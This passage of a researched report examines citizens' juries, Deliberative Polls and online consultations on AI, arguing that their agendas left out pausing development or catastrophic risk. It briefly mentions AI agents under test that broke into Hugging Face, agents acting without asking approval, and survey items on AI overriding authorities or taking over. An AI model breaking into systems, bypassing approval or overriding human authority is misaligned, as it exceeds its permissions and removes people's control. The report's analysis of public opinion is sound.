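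The stakes in that jury were high because a household without power may include someone who depends on a ventilator. But the AI did not cause the shortage, and the jurors were deciding how it should behave once people had given it the choice. Their red lines could rule out particular decisions by the machine. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concentrate on the method and do not analyse the jurors' lists in detail, but they describe nothing resembling a call for a pause in AI development.

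Their main finding is a criticism of their own jury. They studied how the method shaped what people could discuss, using terms from design theory in which an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. A speed bump, for example, requests that drivers slow down without making speeding impossible. They conclude that the jury gave non-experts a hearing and helped them make sense of the technology, but also narrowed the problem before the jurors arrived, discouraged ways of reasoning that did not fit the format, and risked producing the same generic principles that experts write. In their terms, one could say the Belgian panel allowed members to propose a pause but discouraged them from doing so.

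The project's focus narrowed the jury's discussion from the start. Researchers from the social, computer and legal sciences were studying how automated agents might share out energy, and they agreed the jury's question with the company that ran the jury. That question let jurors say how an algorithm should choose between households, but made it harder to ask whether an algorithm should be choosing at all, or whether the region should spend the money on more generating capacity.

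Older juries also mostly dealt with particular uses of AI. Pop Stefanija and Heyman list several, on medical AI and the sharing of health data, biometrics, data governance, and whether an AI system should be more accurate or easier to explain. They believe their own jury may be the only one about a specific AI technology still under development. *From Clicks to Consensus* mentions a 2024 German forum on disinformation whose members worked with online contributions from thousands of people. Organisers have good reasons to prefer such subjects, since a hospital or a regulator can act on the answers, while few public bodies could carry out a citizens' verdict on superintelligence.

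The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a "stakeholder assembly", a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, they were not chosen at random. They called for investment in AI skills, longer-term planning of computing infrastructure, and a legal requirement that companies show a public benefit before they use Scottish health data. They also recommended that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen by lot. The university mentions no discussion of a pause. Many participants work in institutions that use or fund AI, so their recommendations are better evidence of what such institutions want than of what the public thinks.

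## Deliberative Polls and forums convened by AI companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, uses control groups to measure changes in opinion, unlike the organisers of the Swiss assembly and the Belgian panel. Since 2023 it has run Deliberative Polls on chatbots, AI agents, smart glasses and a state law. Several were joint projects with Meta, and one involved six companies. The organisers' guiding questions covered how companies should design AI and how people should use it, but not whether companies should go on developing it.

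### How a control group changes the result

On 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta held an online forum on the principles that should guide chatbots, working with the lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups.

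The polling firm YouGov found the forum's invitees and its control groups through its volunteer panels. It surveyed 16,344 adults, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those interested to the forum and put the other 1,502 in the control groups.

Participants met by video in groups of about ten, moderated by software instead of a person. The software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, and helped each group write questions for panels of competing experts. The groups worked through 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Participants rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), before and after the weekend.

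One proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations to improve the service without telling that person. American participants rated it 5.11 on average before the forum and 4.15 afterwards, while the American control group gave it 5.14 and then 4.77. The estimated effect of deliberation is therefore

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59.

Using unrounded figures, Chang and colleagues give −0.595, significant at the 1% level. The control group's support also fell, by more than a third as much as the participants' did. Answering the first survey may have made people think harder about privacy, and AI was in the news that week because Britain's summit was about to open.

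A net fall of 0.6 is modest, equivalent to one participant in five lowering their rating by three points and nobody else changing. Even so, among American participants, opposition rose from 36% to 52%, support fell from 44% to 34%, and the share who did not know fell from 10% to 4%. These percentages include the background change that the control group also showed.

The same proposal gave different results in the other countries:

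| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | 5.75 | 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | 5.07 | 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.60 |

German participants' support fell by 0.91, but support in the German control group fell by half as much, and chance could explain the rest. Brazil had the largest net effect of the four countries, although Brazilian participants already supported the idea less than the control group did before the discussions.

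Uneven participation weakens every figure in the study. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people willing to answer a questionnaire. Subtracting each group's starting views corrects for this only if both groups' views would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

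To check, Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' first answers on 36 proposals. The groups differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain, three in Brazil and 13 in Germany. Chance alone would produce about two per country. German participants first rated the idea that informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots at 3.77, against 4.83 in the control group. After the forum they rated it 4.31, closer to the control group's score. Some of that rise may be an unusually low first score returning to normal rather than persuasion.

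### Does deliberation make people more favourable to AI?

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries after the forum, from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 78% to 82% in Brazil and from 66% to 75% in Spain. In *Navigating the Future of AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the results, associate director Alice Siu said the shift underscored the value of informed discussion.

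Older evidence from an experiment with a control group supports her view. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants in the Deliberative Poll on refugees, welfare and parole became more supportive of using AI in those decisions after learning about them.

The 2023 evidence is weaker than the announcement suggests. Chang and colleagues published the control comparison for the proposals but not for the question about AI's overall impact. Three of the four rises on that question are under five points, and the control groups' answers on past conversations show how much opinion can shift without deliberation. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose, from 60% to 71%, so some may have warmed to AI by using it, regardless of what they heard at the forum.

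The participants also became more aware of some harms. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69% among Americans and from 53% to 64% among Spaniards. In Germany, the share who thought chatbots raised concerns about privacy rose from 59% to 69%. But the share who thought chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically fell in every country.

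The proposals are a better test because each has a control comparison. The table below sorts the 144 results (36 proposals in four countries) by direction. "Looser" means participants became more willing to let chatbots do something, or to let companies notify users less often. "Tighter" means they became more willing to restrict chatbots. A few proposals were a matter of judgement to classify. Proposals about which sources a chatbot should use have their own column because they fit neither description.

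| Country | Looser | Tighter | Sources of information | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1 | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Germany | 4 | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| Spain | 6 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 7 | 114 |

Deliberation had a significant effect in 30 of 144 tests. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, so most of the 30 are probably real, but there is no way to tell which. Brazilians had the most positive view of AI before and after the forum, yet five of their seven shifts were towards tighter limits. Asking only a general question about AI's impact would not reveal this.

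Eight of the 13 shifts toward looser rules came with a condition, usually that the user must know what the chatbot is doing. The clearest case is the Spanish participants, whose support for using past conversations without notice fell from 5.04 to 4.34. Their support for using them if users know, and can read and delete the record, rose from 7.32 to 8.15. Whether they became more favourable to AI therefore depends on the proposal.

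Some opinions stayed almost the same. Large majorities in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, without romance, and after the weekend these majorities were between 73% and 78%. Chang and colleagues point out that such results also matter, because these participants kept their view after hearing the opposing arguments.

Deliberation can therefore raise general approval of AI while making people stricter about particular uses. Whether approval rises probably depends on what participants learn about. The people in these polls learned about chatbots that answer questions and algorithms that help officials, so we can't infer from their answers how they would respond to a weekend spent learning about loss of control of AI.

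### Agents and the safeguards participants wanted

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents in October 2024. An agent is a program that acts on a user's behalf, for example by booking a flight, instead of only answering questions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports another 1,033 people in control groups. Each country deliberated separately, so the forum was really five polls.

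The organisers asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users know about it and can control it. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. They also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In 2023, only 43% of American and 40% of German participants wanted humanlike chatbots at the end of their forum. No country took part in both years, so the difference may reflect national attitudes, the wording or the passage of a year.

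The next forum on agents, which the lab calls the Industry-Wide Forum, took place in November 2025 with Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash, Microsoft and the Canadian AI developer Cohere. It had 503 participants from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.

Participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of agents handling medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as privacy protection or a requirement that a person approve an action before the agent completes it (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*). They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred that agents ask users about cultural norms rather than guess from their location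 or language.

The organisers already had reason to expect support for human approval. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, had surveyed more than a thousand people around the world, and its findings fed into the forum. In the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. These respondents had not deliberated, yet they held much the same view as the forum's participants, so the preference for human approval does not seem to depend on a briefing.

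How much protection approval gives can depend on how many requests a person has to approve. Suppose a haulage firm gives Marta, its bookkeeper, an agent that pays suppliers. The agent prepares each payment, shows her the amount and account number, and waits for her approval. This protects the firm against a wrong amount or a forged invoice. But if there are 200 payments a day, she'll probably start approving them without reading, and the protection will weaken.

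The approval button does not protect the user from an agent that finds a way to act without asking, which is the case that people worried about catastrophic risk have in mind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at OpenAI, with no customer to approve each step. Support for approval shows that people want to stay in control of AI, but not that they have thought about losing control or would consider an approval button enough to prevent it.

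Meta and the lab also held forums on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, in the United States and India. In the American forum of November 2025, participants weighed the benefits of the devices against the data they would have to share. The report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has sections on wearables ten years from now and on who should decide where people may use AI glasses. In both countries, participants strongly supported user control over data collection but differed on how much oversight they wanted from governments and other institutions, according to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies.

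Siu has announced an Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum among earlier polls. If the organisers repeat the 2025 questions, they can compare American and Indian views of AI agents from before and after the Hugging Face incident, which few pollsters have been able to do.

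### A national poll on the Colorado AI Act

In October 2025 the lab also ran a Deliberative Poll on the proposals in the Colorado AI Act, which state lawmakers passed in 2024 to protect consumers from discrimination by algorithms. Lawmakers later delayed enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology.

The Act covers predictive systems that help make decisions about people, such as software that scores job applicants or tenants. It has little to do with the chatbots and agents discussed in Meta's forums. The Act requires an organisation to tell people before it uses a predictive system on them. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must give its reasons, let them correct the data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. The state's attorney general enforces these duties, and individuals cannot sue under the Act, as the Future of Privacy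 Forum explains.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a forum with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop predictive systems and those that use them, all of which concern present harms. The paper leaves the shifts in opinion to a separate final report.

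The size of the groups determines how large a shift the poll could detect. For an average rating on the 0-to-10 scale, the 95% margin of error on the net effect is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s × √(1/participants + 1/controls),

where s is the standard deviation of individual changes, a measure of how much people's answers typically move between the two surveys. A value of 3 fits the 2023 forum well. With 393 American participants and 244 controls it gives a margin of 0.48. On the 0-to-10 proposals in that forum, the American effects of 0.51 and above were significant, while those of 0.44 and below were not.

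With the same scale and the same value of s, the margin in the Colorado poll would be about 0.55 for the national sample and about 1.1 for the Colorado sample. Only one of the 144 net effects in Meta's 2023 forum was larger than 1.1. Even where the 52 people from Colorado seem not to have changed their minds about a proposal, they may therefore have shifted as much as participants in Meta's forum did on almost any proposal. The national sample can show moderate shifts but would miss many small ones.

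This is a pity, because Colorado's lawmakers were the ones with a decision to make. They can use the final ratings of those 52 people to estimate what residents think after learning about the Act, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To learn whether deliberation changed those ratings, they would have to rely mostly on the national sample.

### What the participants could not vote for

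Nearly all the questions in these polls were about how AI should behave or how organisations should use it. In 2023 the strictest options limited a chatbot to the task it was built for, barred it from romance, or kept it from using personal data. A participant who thought companies should not release such chatbots could rate every permissive proposal at 0, but the researchers would have recorded this as a strong view on chatbot design. The guiding questions of the 2024 and 2025 forums also assumed that agents would be in use. The Colorado participants considered what legal duties developers should have, which is closer to regulation than to design but still assumes that the systems will be in use.

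The option closest to a ban came up in one of the lab's smaller events, an online discussion for high school teachers, also described by Stanford CDDRL. The teachers considered whether schools should block AI on their Wi-Fi or let teachers and students work out appropriate use. This shows that a Deliberative Poll can include the option of refusing a technology.

Catastrophic risk was absent from the 2023 survey too. Participants responded to three statements about AI's benefits and five about its harms, which were wrong answers, threats to privacy, students' loss of critical thinking, bias, and false news. In their conclusions, Chang and colleagues mention risks that participants highlighted, such as job displacement, privacy violations and misinformation. In the Industry-Wide Forum, "higher-risk" tasks were medical and financial ones, so the results include a good deal about risk, but all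 of it concerns everyday uses.

Participants may still have raised extinction in the 166 small groups, and the software let groups write their own questions for the experts. Chang and colleagues planned further reports on the arguments participants used. Since the agenda gave people no reason to mention catastrophe, counting how often it came up would be a useful measure of how much the risk was on their minds.

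The lack of a stop option matters because of how companies can use the results. In its summary of the 2024 forum, Meta writes that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon and that the consultation helps it understand people's views "on the path toward developing this technology". Participants were asked about memory, personalisation and cultural adaptation, but did not consider whether Meta should build superintelligence. A person can want a chatbot to remember her allergies and still oppose building superintelligence, and American polls have found majorities for banning or delaying AI smarter than humans.

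Company involvement cannot fully explain such narrow agendas. The lab names no corporate partner for its Colorado poll, which also covered only present harms, and the older poll on refugees, welfare and parole did not address the future of AI either. Deliberative Polls work best with specific proposals that have clear arguments on both sides, and pollsters can write these more easily about data deletion than about extinction. But a proposal to pause AI development would fit the format well enough. Supporters could argue that a pause would give more time to test systems, and opponents could argue that it would lose medical benefits and that other countries might carry on. Deliberative Polls have covered large, slow dangers before, including climate change.

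The lab's recent work also leans towards the use of AI. Its July 2026 symposium, "Understanding AI Adoption", invited papers on trust, AI literacy and strategies for overcoming obstacles to adoption. Those are reasonable subjects, and low literacy does keep people from useful tools. But that framing makes it hard to describe someone who understands AI and has decided against it, except as a person facing an obstacle.

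### Who chose the topics and what the companies did afterwards

Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The companies had a similar role in the Industry-Wide Forum. The lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, described the forum as a way to gather public feedback on complex questions that the AI industry was considering while developing agents. By that description, the questions came from the industry.

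Outside reviewers checked the 2025 briefings for balance and accuracy. They included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital-rights group), and academics from Ashoka University and a technology institute in Jodhpur. Some of the same people answered participants' questions as expert panellists. This review was a real safeguard against biased information, because a company that wanted to hide the risks of agents that handle money would have had to get its version past people with no stake in selling them. But a reviewer checking whether a briefing on agents is balanced has no particular reason to question the choice of agents as the subject. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the forum and supplied survey findings to it, so it was less detached than a reviewer new to the materials.

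Several results may have been unwelcome to companies. Participants opposed using past conversations without telling users, and most wanted chatbots to stay out of romance. Meta deserves credit for publishing these findings. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote as Meta's governance director that the company was releasing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for working with the industry because large companies lead the field, and the ethical problems that ordinary people see in it could go unnoticed in the competition for the market.

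There is little evidence of what changed afterwards. Meta (2024) said that input from the 2023 forum had been important in shaping its AI products and services, but did not name a product or a change. Early the next year, when announcing the 2024 results, it promised to explain on its Transparency Center website how it was acting on the findings. It also promised to call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how it had responded. On the web page listing its forums, Meta repeats that it will report their effect on its decisions over time. Its pages on the 2024 and 2025 forums, updated in March 2026, summarise the findings but name no product that Meta altered because of them.

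Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the views of participants in the Industry-Wide Forum underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. She may well be right, but a result that confirms what a company was already doing can't show that the company listens. Better evidence would be a plan that the company dropped because participants rejected it. For the 2023 forum, outsiders can look for such evidence by checking whether Meta's chatbots now use past conversations without telling people.

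In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu argues that companies should go further and treat public input as an essential part of product development, and that policymakers should create incentives for deliberation. Otherwise, she writes, teams under pressure to move fast will keep making the decisions behind the scenes. Her proposal would involve the public earlier, but mostly in products that a company has already decided to develop.

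In December 2025 the lab, the Hoover Institution and Pepperdine University held a symposium in Washington with representatives of Meta and Cohere and two members of Congress, according to the Hoover Institution. The discussions covered bias in hiring software, AI in schools and the public's views on governing AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that policymakers would have to deal with a public that distrusts AI more than other societies do. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted regulators in each sector, rather than a central authority, to oversee AI. The choice of poll questions matters more when legislators take part in such discussions, because they may assume that the polls covered the public's main concerns.

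Independent researchers have started to examine such forums. A technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr, summarised in The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, looks at who commissioned large technology companies' projects, what their remit was and what came of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run public-input exercises, mostly online. Meta has said it will support a group of outside researchers to evaluate the data from its forums and publish their own papers. These researchers could start with the control groups' answers on whether AI has a positive impact, if they were asked that question, and then read the small-group discussions for any mention of catastrophe.

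## Online ranking exercises and global consultations

Participants in Meta's forums rated proposals that the organisers had written. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit whose survey later fed into the Industry-Wide Forum, ran a more open exercise with OpenAI. A thousand Americans ranked statements about making AI safe and could add their own. Some statements concerned AI taking over, so this is one of the few exercises in which ordinary people weighed catastrophic AI risk and present harms on the same list.

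### The 2023 exercise with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a sample that matched the American census on age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks, participants used a website called All Our Ideas to choose between pairs of statements. Each statement had to finish a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". Of the 136 statements, 92 came from the organisers and 44 from participants.

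To produce findings that somebody could use, the organisers wrote their 92 statements around possible evaluations, the tests that researchers run on a model to see, for example, whether it pretends to be human. As a "committed audience", OpenAI agreed to attend a discussion with some of the participants and respond to the report, but it did not promise to act on the results.

### How the Priority Score works

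Salganik and Levy (2012), who created All Our Ideas, explain its method in *Wiki surveys*. Estimating properly how often a statement would beat a random rival took about 36 hours of computing for each of their data sets, and they wanted visitors to see scores at once, so the website uses a shortcut:

score = (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2) × 100

The Collective Intelligence Project says its Priority Score depends on the ratio of wins to losses. This fits a shortcut that adds 1 to a statement's wins, divides by its number of pairs plus 2, and multiplies by 100. By this formula, a statement that wins 66 of its 98 pairs would score 67, the same as the top statement in 2023, and one that wins 34 would score 35.

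The added 1 and 2 give a statement a score of 50 before anyone has voted on it. A statement that had won its only contest would score 67, since (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 0 + 2) is two-thirds. A score is therefore hard to judge without the number of votes behind it, which the organisers' lists of the most and least popular statements omit. That number was probably large, since the average statement would have appeared in nearly 300 pairs if each participant voted 20 times. The website also gives priority to pairs that have appeared less often, which helps statements added late to catch up.

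Salganik and Levy point out that the shortcut ignores the strength of a statement's opponents, so beating a popular statement counts no more than beating an unpopular one. They also note that it gives more influence to people who vote more often, so 100 votes from one person count as much as one vote each from 100 people. When New York City used the site to plan a greener city, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, and limiting everyone to ten would have discarded about three-quarters of them. The organisers of the 2023 exercise matched their participants to the census, but the votes would match the census only if every group voted equally often. Even so, the shortcut and the full method agreed closely in Salganik and Levy's two test cases, with a correlation of about 0.95.

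Scores are relative, so a score of 35 does not mean that 35% of people agree with a statement. If Marta, the invented accountant, wanted both "sufficient regulations" and governments to regulate AI as strictly as nuclear weapons, she would have to reject one whenever the website paired them.

### Where catastrophic risk ranked

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. The table lists them from highest to lowest.

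| Rank | Category | Subject of the statements | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human control and monitoring of AI systems | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | How well people understand AI | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, transparency, accountability | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, weapons, false information | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
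| 6 | Advanced AI | Agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies, arms races, open-source models | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright and obedience to the law | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Privacy, child safety, toxicity, persuasion | 18 |
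| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility | Who can use AI and whom it affects | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference | Fear of heavy-handed regulation | 3 |

Advanced AI ranked third among the eleven categories that describe a type of risk, behind misuse and performance. Discrimination and job loss, two of the harms that critics of the extinction warnings mention most, ranked lower. The Swiss respondents who put dangerous AI above job losses as a policy priority gave a similar answer.

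The order is less secure than it looks. The numbers in the last column add up to 166, although there were 136 statements, so the organisers probably counted some statements under more than one heading. The advanced AI category has ten statements, so if one had scored 35 instead of 60, the average would have been 2.5 points lower. That could have moved the category down a place or two if the averages were close.

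Catastrophic risk also appears in other categories. Misuse includes biological weapons as well as scams, ecosystem includes arms races, and oversight covers whether people can control AI systems at all. These categories placed first, fourth and seventh, but their rankings could reflect concern about extinction, about present harms such as benefit decisions made without a human check, or both.

The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, because oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest. But that conclusion compares remedies with dangers. A voter worried about extinction and a voter who has lost money to a scam may both choose "sufficient regulations", which scored 66. Both want rules, but the organisers would need to ask another question to find out which danger those rules should address first.

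The statement "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, the third-lowest result. The top statement, at 67, was that people should understand AI fully and not rely on something they don't understand. Some voters may have rejected the nuclear statement because it makes two claims at once, or because they found the comparison absurd for the chatbots of 2023. Others may have wanted strict regulation but preferred a rival statement with milder wording. Still, anyone who thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons had a chance to say so, and the statement lost about two contests in three. This counts against the claim that Americans already wanted drastic controls in mid-2023.

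The organisers made six recommendations, on monitoring AI after release, testing for overreliance, enforcing usage policies, sharing data about use, educating the public and creating more forums. None is aimed at advanced AI, although it ranked third among the risks. In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation and mentioned work already under way, but did not address the statements about AI taking over.

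The six participants who met OpenAI afterwards came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk than the recommendations did. One worried that AI would eventually make every decision better than people could, and that once governments relied on it, people would no longer control their own lives. That might turn out better, the participant added, "but it also scares me a lot." The organisers classed this worry as overreliance, but it describes a gradual loss of human control without any AI rebelling, which some researchers would count as catastrophic if it were irreversible.

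### The statement the moderators removed

Before voting began, the organisers decided to exclude duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant remarks, and statements they could not act on. They gave "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." as an example of the last kind.

The rule made sense for a project that was choosing tests for language models, since nobody can design a test around the wish that the model did not exist. But OpenAI could act on the statement by not training its next model, and Congress could act on it by forbidding the training. The objection to AI doesn't grammatically complete the sentence about making AI safe, but that doesn't explain its removal, because the statement about nuclear weapons doesn't complete the sentence either and it stayed in.

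The removal meant that participants could not vote for stopping AI, so the exercise provides no evidence of how much support a pause would have had. The nuclear statement is a poor substitute, because governments regulate nuclear weapons but have not stopped making them, and some people who want a pause would not choose that comparison.

The rule also distorts the organisers' finding that people "categorically reject" an unregulated approach. The pool included a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild", which came last with 20, but it did not include the opposite extreme of having no AI at all. Voters could therefore reject only one extreme, and readers might wrongly infer that the American public favoured a middle position.

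Participants' own statements may have mattered more than the organisers'. Participants wrote all five of the top-scoring statements, although they contributed fewer than a third of the pool. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in 330. Salganik and Levy found a similar pattern in New York, where residents wrote eight of the ten most popular ideas. Contributed ideas there scored lower on average but varied more, so the best and the worst often came from the public. The statement about not dabbling in AI might have scored very badly or very well.

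Organisers of wiki surveys normally screen the ideas that participants contribute. New York officials admitted 244 of 464 ideas, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development admitted 231 of 534 in a survey about education, leaving out those they thought inappropriate or duplicates. Testing whether somebody can act on a statement gives organisers more power over the outcome than screening for these reasons does. Publishing the number of statements rejected for each reason would show how many participants had tried to say that AI development should stop.

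### What Collective Constitutional AI asked

The same year, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic on an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a written list of principles that a company uses to train a model. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a representative sample of about a thousand Americans helped answer the core question, "What behavioral principles does the public want AI to follow?"

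*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) took public input further than most consultations do by producing a working model. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on the method, describes the steps: the organisers collect suggested guidelines and votes, select guidelines based on the votes, group and rewrite them by hand, and then train and test a model.

The question did not cover whether Anthropic should train such a model or how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable. Someone who wanted a pause could have suggested principles for a cautious chatbot, but a chatbot cannot follow a principle that it should not exist. Majority voting narrows the result further. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) accepts that the publicly written constitution worked as well as the company's own, or better, but criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. If a fifth of participants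 cared intensely about loss of control and the rest were indifferent, a principle about it could fail for lack of votes.

### The Global Dialogues

Since 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project has run a series of international consultations called Global Dialogues. They are separate from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a July 2026 meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society previewed in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026). The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, with participants recruited through Prolific, the panel of paid volunteers that Hoes and Gilardi also used. Participants answer questions on a platform called Remesh, where they can also write opinions and vote on other people's.

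The pilot had 1,200 participants in 68 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report*. More than 75% preferred international coordination of AI to separate national approaches. A similar share would give up significant benefits, including advances in health and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. This finding is the closest the pilot came to catastrophic risk. It is stronger than the results of most polls in which people say they prefer caution, because participants were told what they would lose.

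Most of the fears that the organisers quote from the pilot are about who makes decisions. One participant feared that a government with full control over AI would suppress people's rights. Another feared that AI would decide whether a child is born or a person dies, "even if it is for the greater good". Both are fears of losing control to a government or to a machine that people have put in charge, which could happen without an AI system escaping.

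Later rounds suggest that some people would willingly hand control to AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the project's *Democracy and AI*, 28% agreed that AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Yet in the round on agents, about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes settings. Some participants must hold both views, perhaps because they picture a medical appointment when asked about permission and a corrupt ministry when asked about authorities.

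The project's summaries give no figures on fear of extinction or of AI escaping human control, but they cover trust and jobs in much more detail. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, reports that 55% trust AI chatbots, only about 34% trust the companies that make them, and 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives. It also reports that 28% expected AI to make good jobs easier to find and 55% expected it to make them harder to find, although 53% thought AI would improve their community's wellbeing.

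*Democracy and AI* gives some different figures. It reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local representatives. This is probably an error, since the Collective Intelligence Project reported 38% for the sixth round and said the result had been steady in every round. The review also reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues, whereas the sample sizes in the project's own table add up to 6,500 for the first six.

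In 2026 the eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that six in ten knew somebody who had lost a job to automation, and 40% expected their own job to be automated within a decade. Participants also chose between two futures in which AI does most tasks, one with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours and the other with a guaranteed income. The future with jobs was chosen by 52% and the one with an income by 39%. Participants who wanted to prevent AI from doing most tasks could not choose that.

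The project invites laboratories, governments and civil society groups to submit questions, including ones about the risks that concern them most, so those who want better evidence on catastrophic risk could ask for it. Its funders have included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Google's charitable arm.

### Differences between world regions

The table sets out the main regional differences in the Global Dialogues, from the sixth round, on agents, and the eighth, on the economy.

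| Region | Trust (sixth round) | Jobs and benefits (eighth round) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | About one in three trust AI companies; less confidence in government | Guaranteed jobs clearly preferred to guaranteed income |
| Europe | More trust in public institutions and regulation than in technology companies | Job loss narrowly the main reason to share AI's wealth (41%, against 39% for shared human knowledge) |
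| Africa | Moderate trust in AI, strong wish for human oversight | 80% in sub-Saharan Africa expect benefits to reach their region |
| Middle East | Moderate trust in AI, strong wish for human oversight | 50%, with North Africa, give job loss as the main reason to share AI's wealth |
| North America | Optimistic about innovation, sceptical about accountability | Jobs 47%, income 41% |

Other surveys have partly similar results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which brings together polls from more than 30 countries, finds Southeast Asians consistently the most optimistic about AI and North Americans and Europeans more sceptical. But national wealth does not explain the differences between countries in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which found that 40% of Generation Z in both India and the United States were strongly concerned about AI's dangers, as were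 39% in Indonesia. The figure was about 13% in China, and Japan and Italy were also near the bottom.

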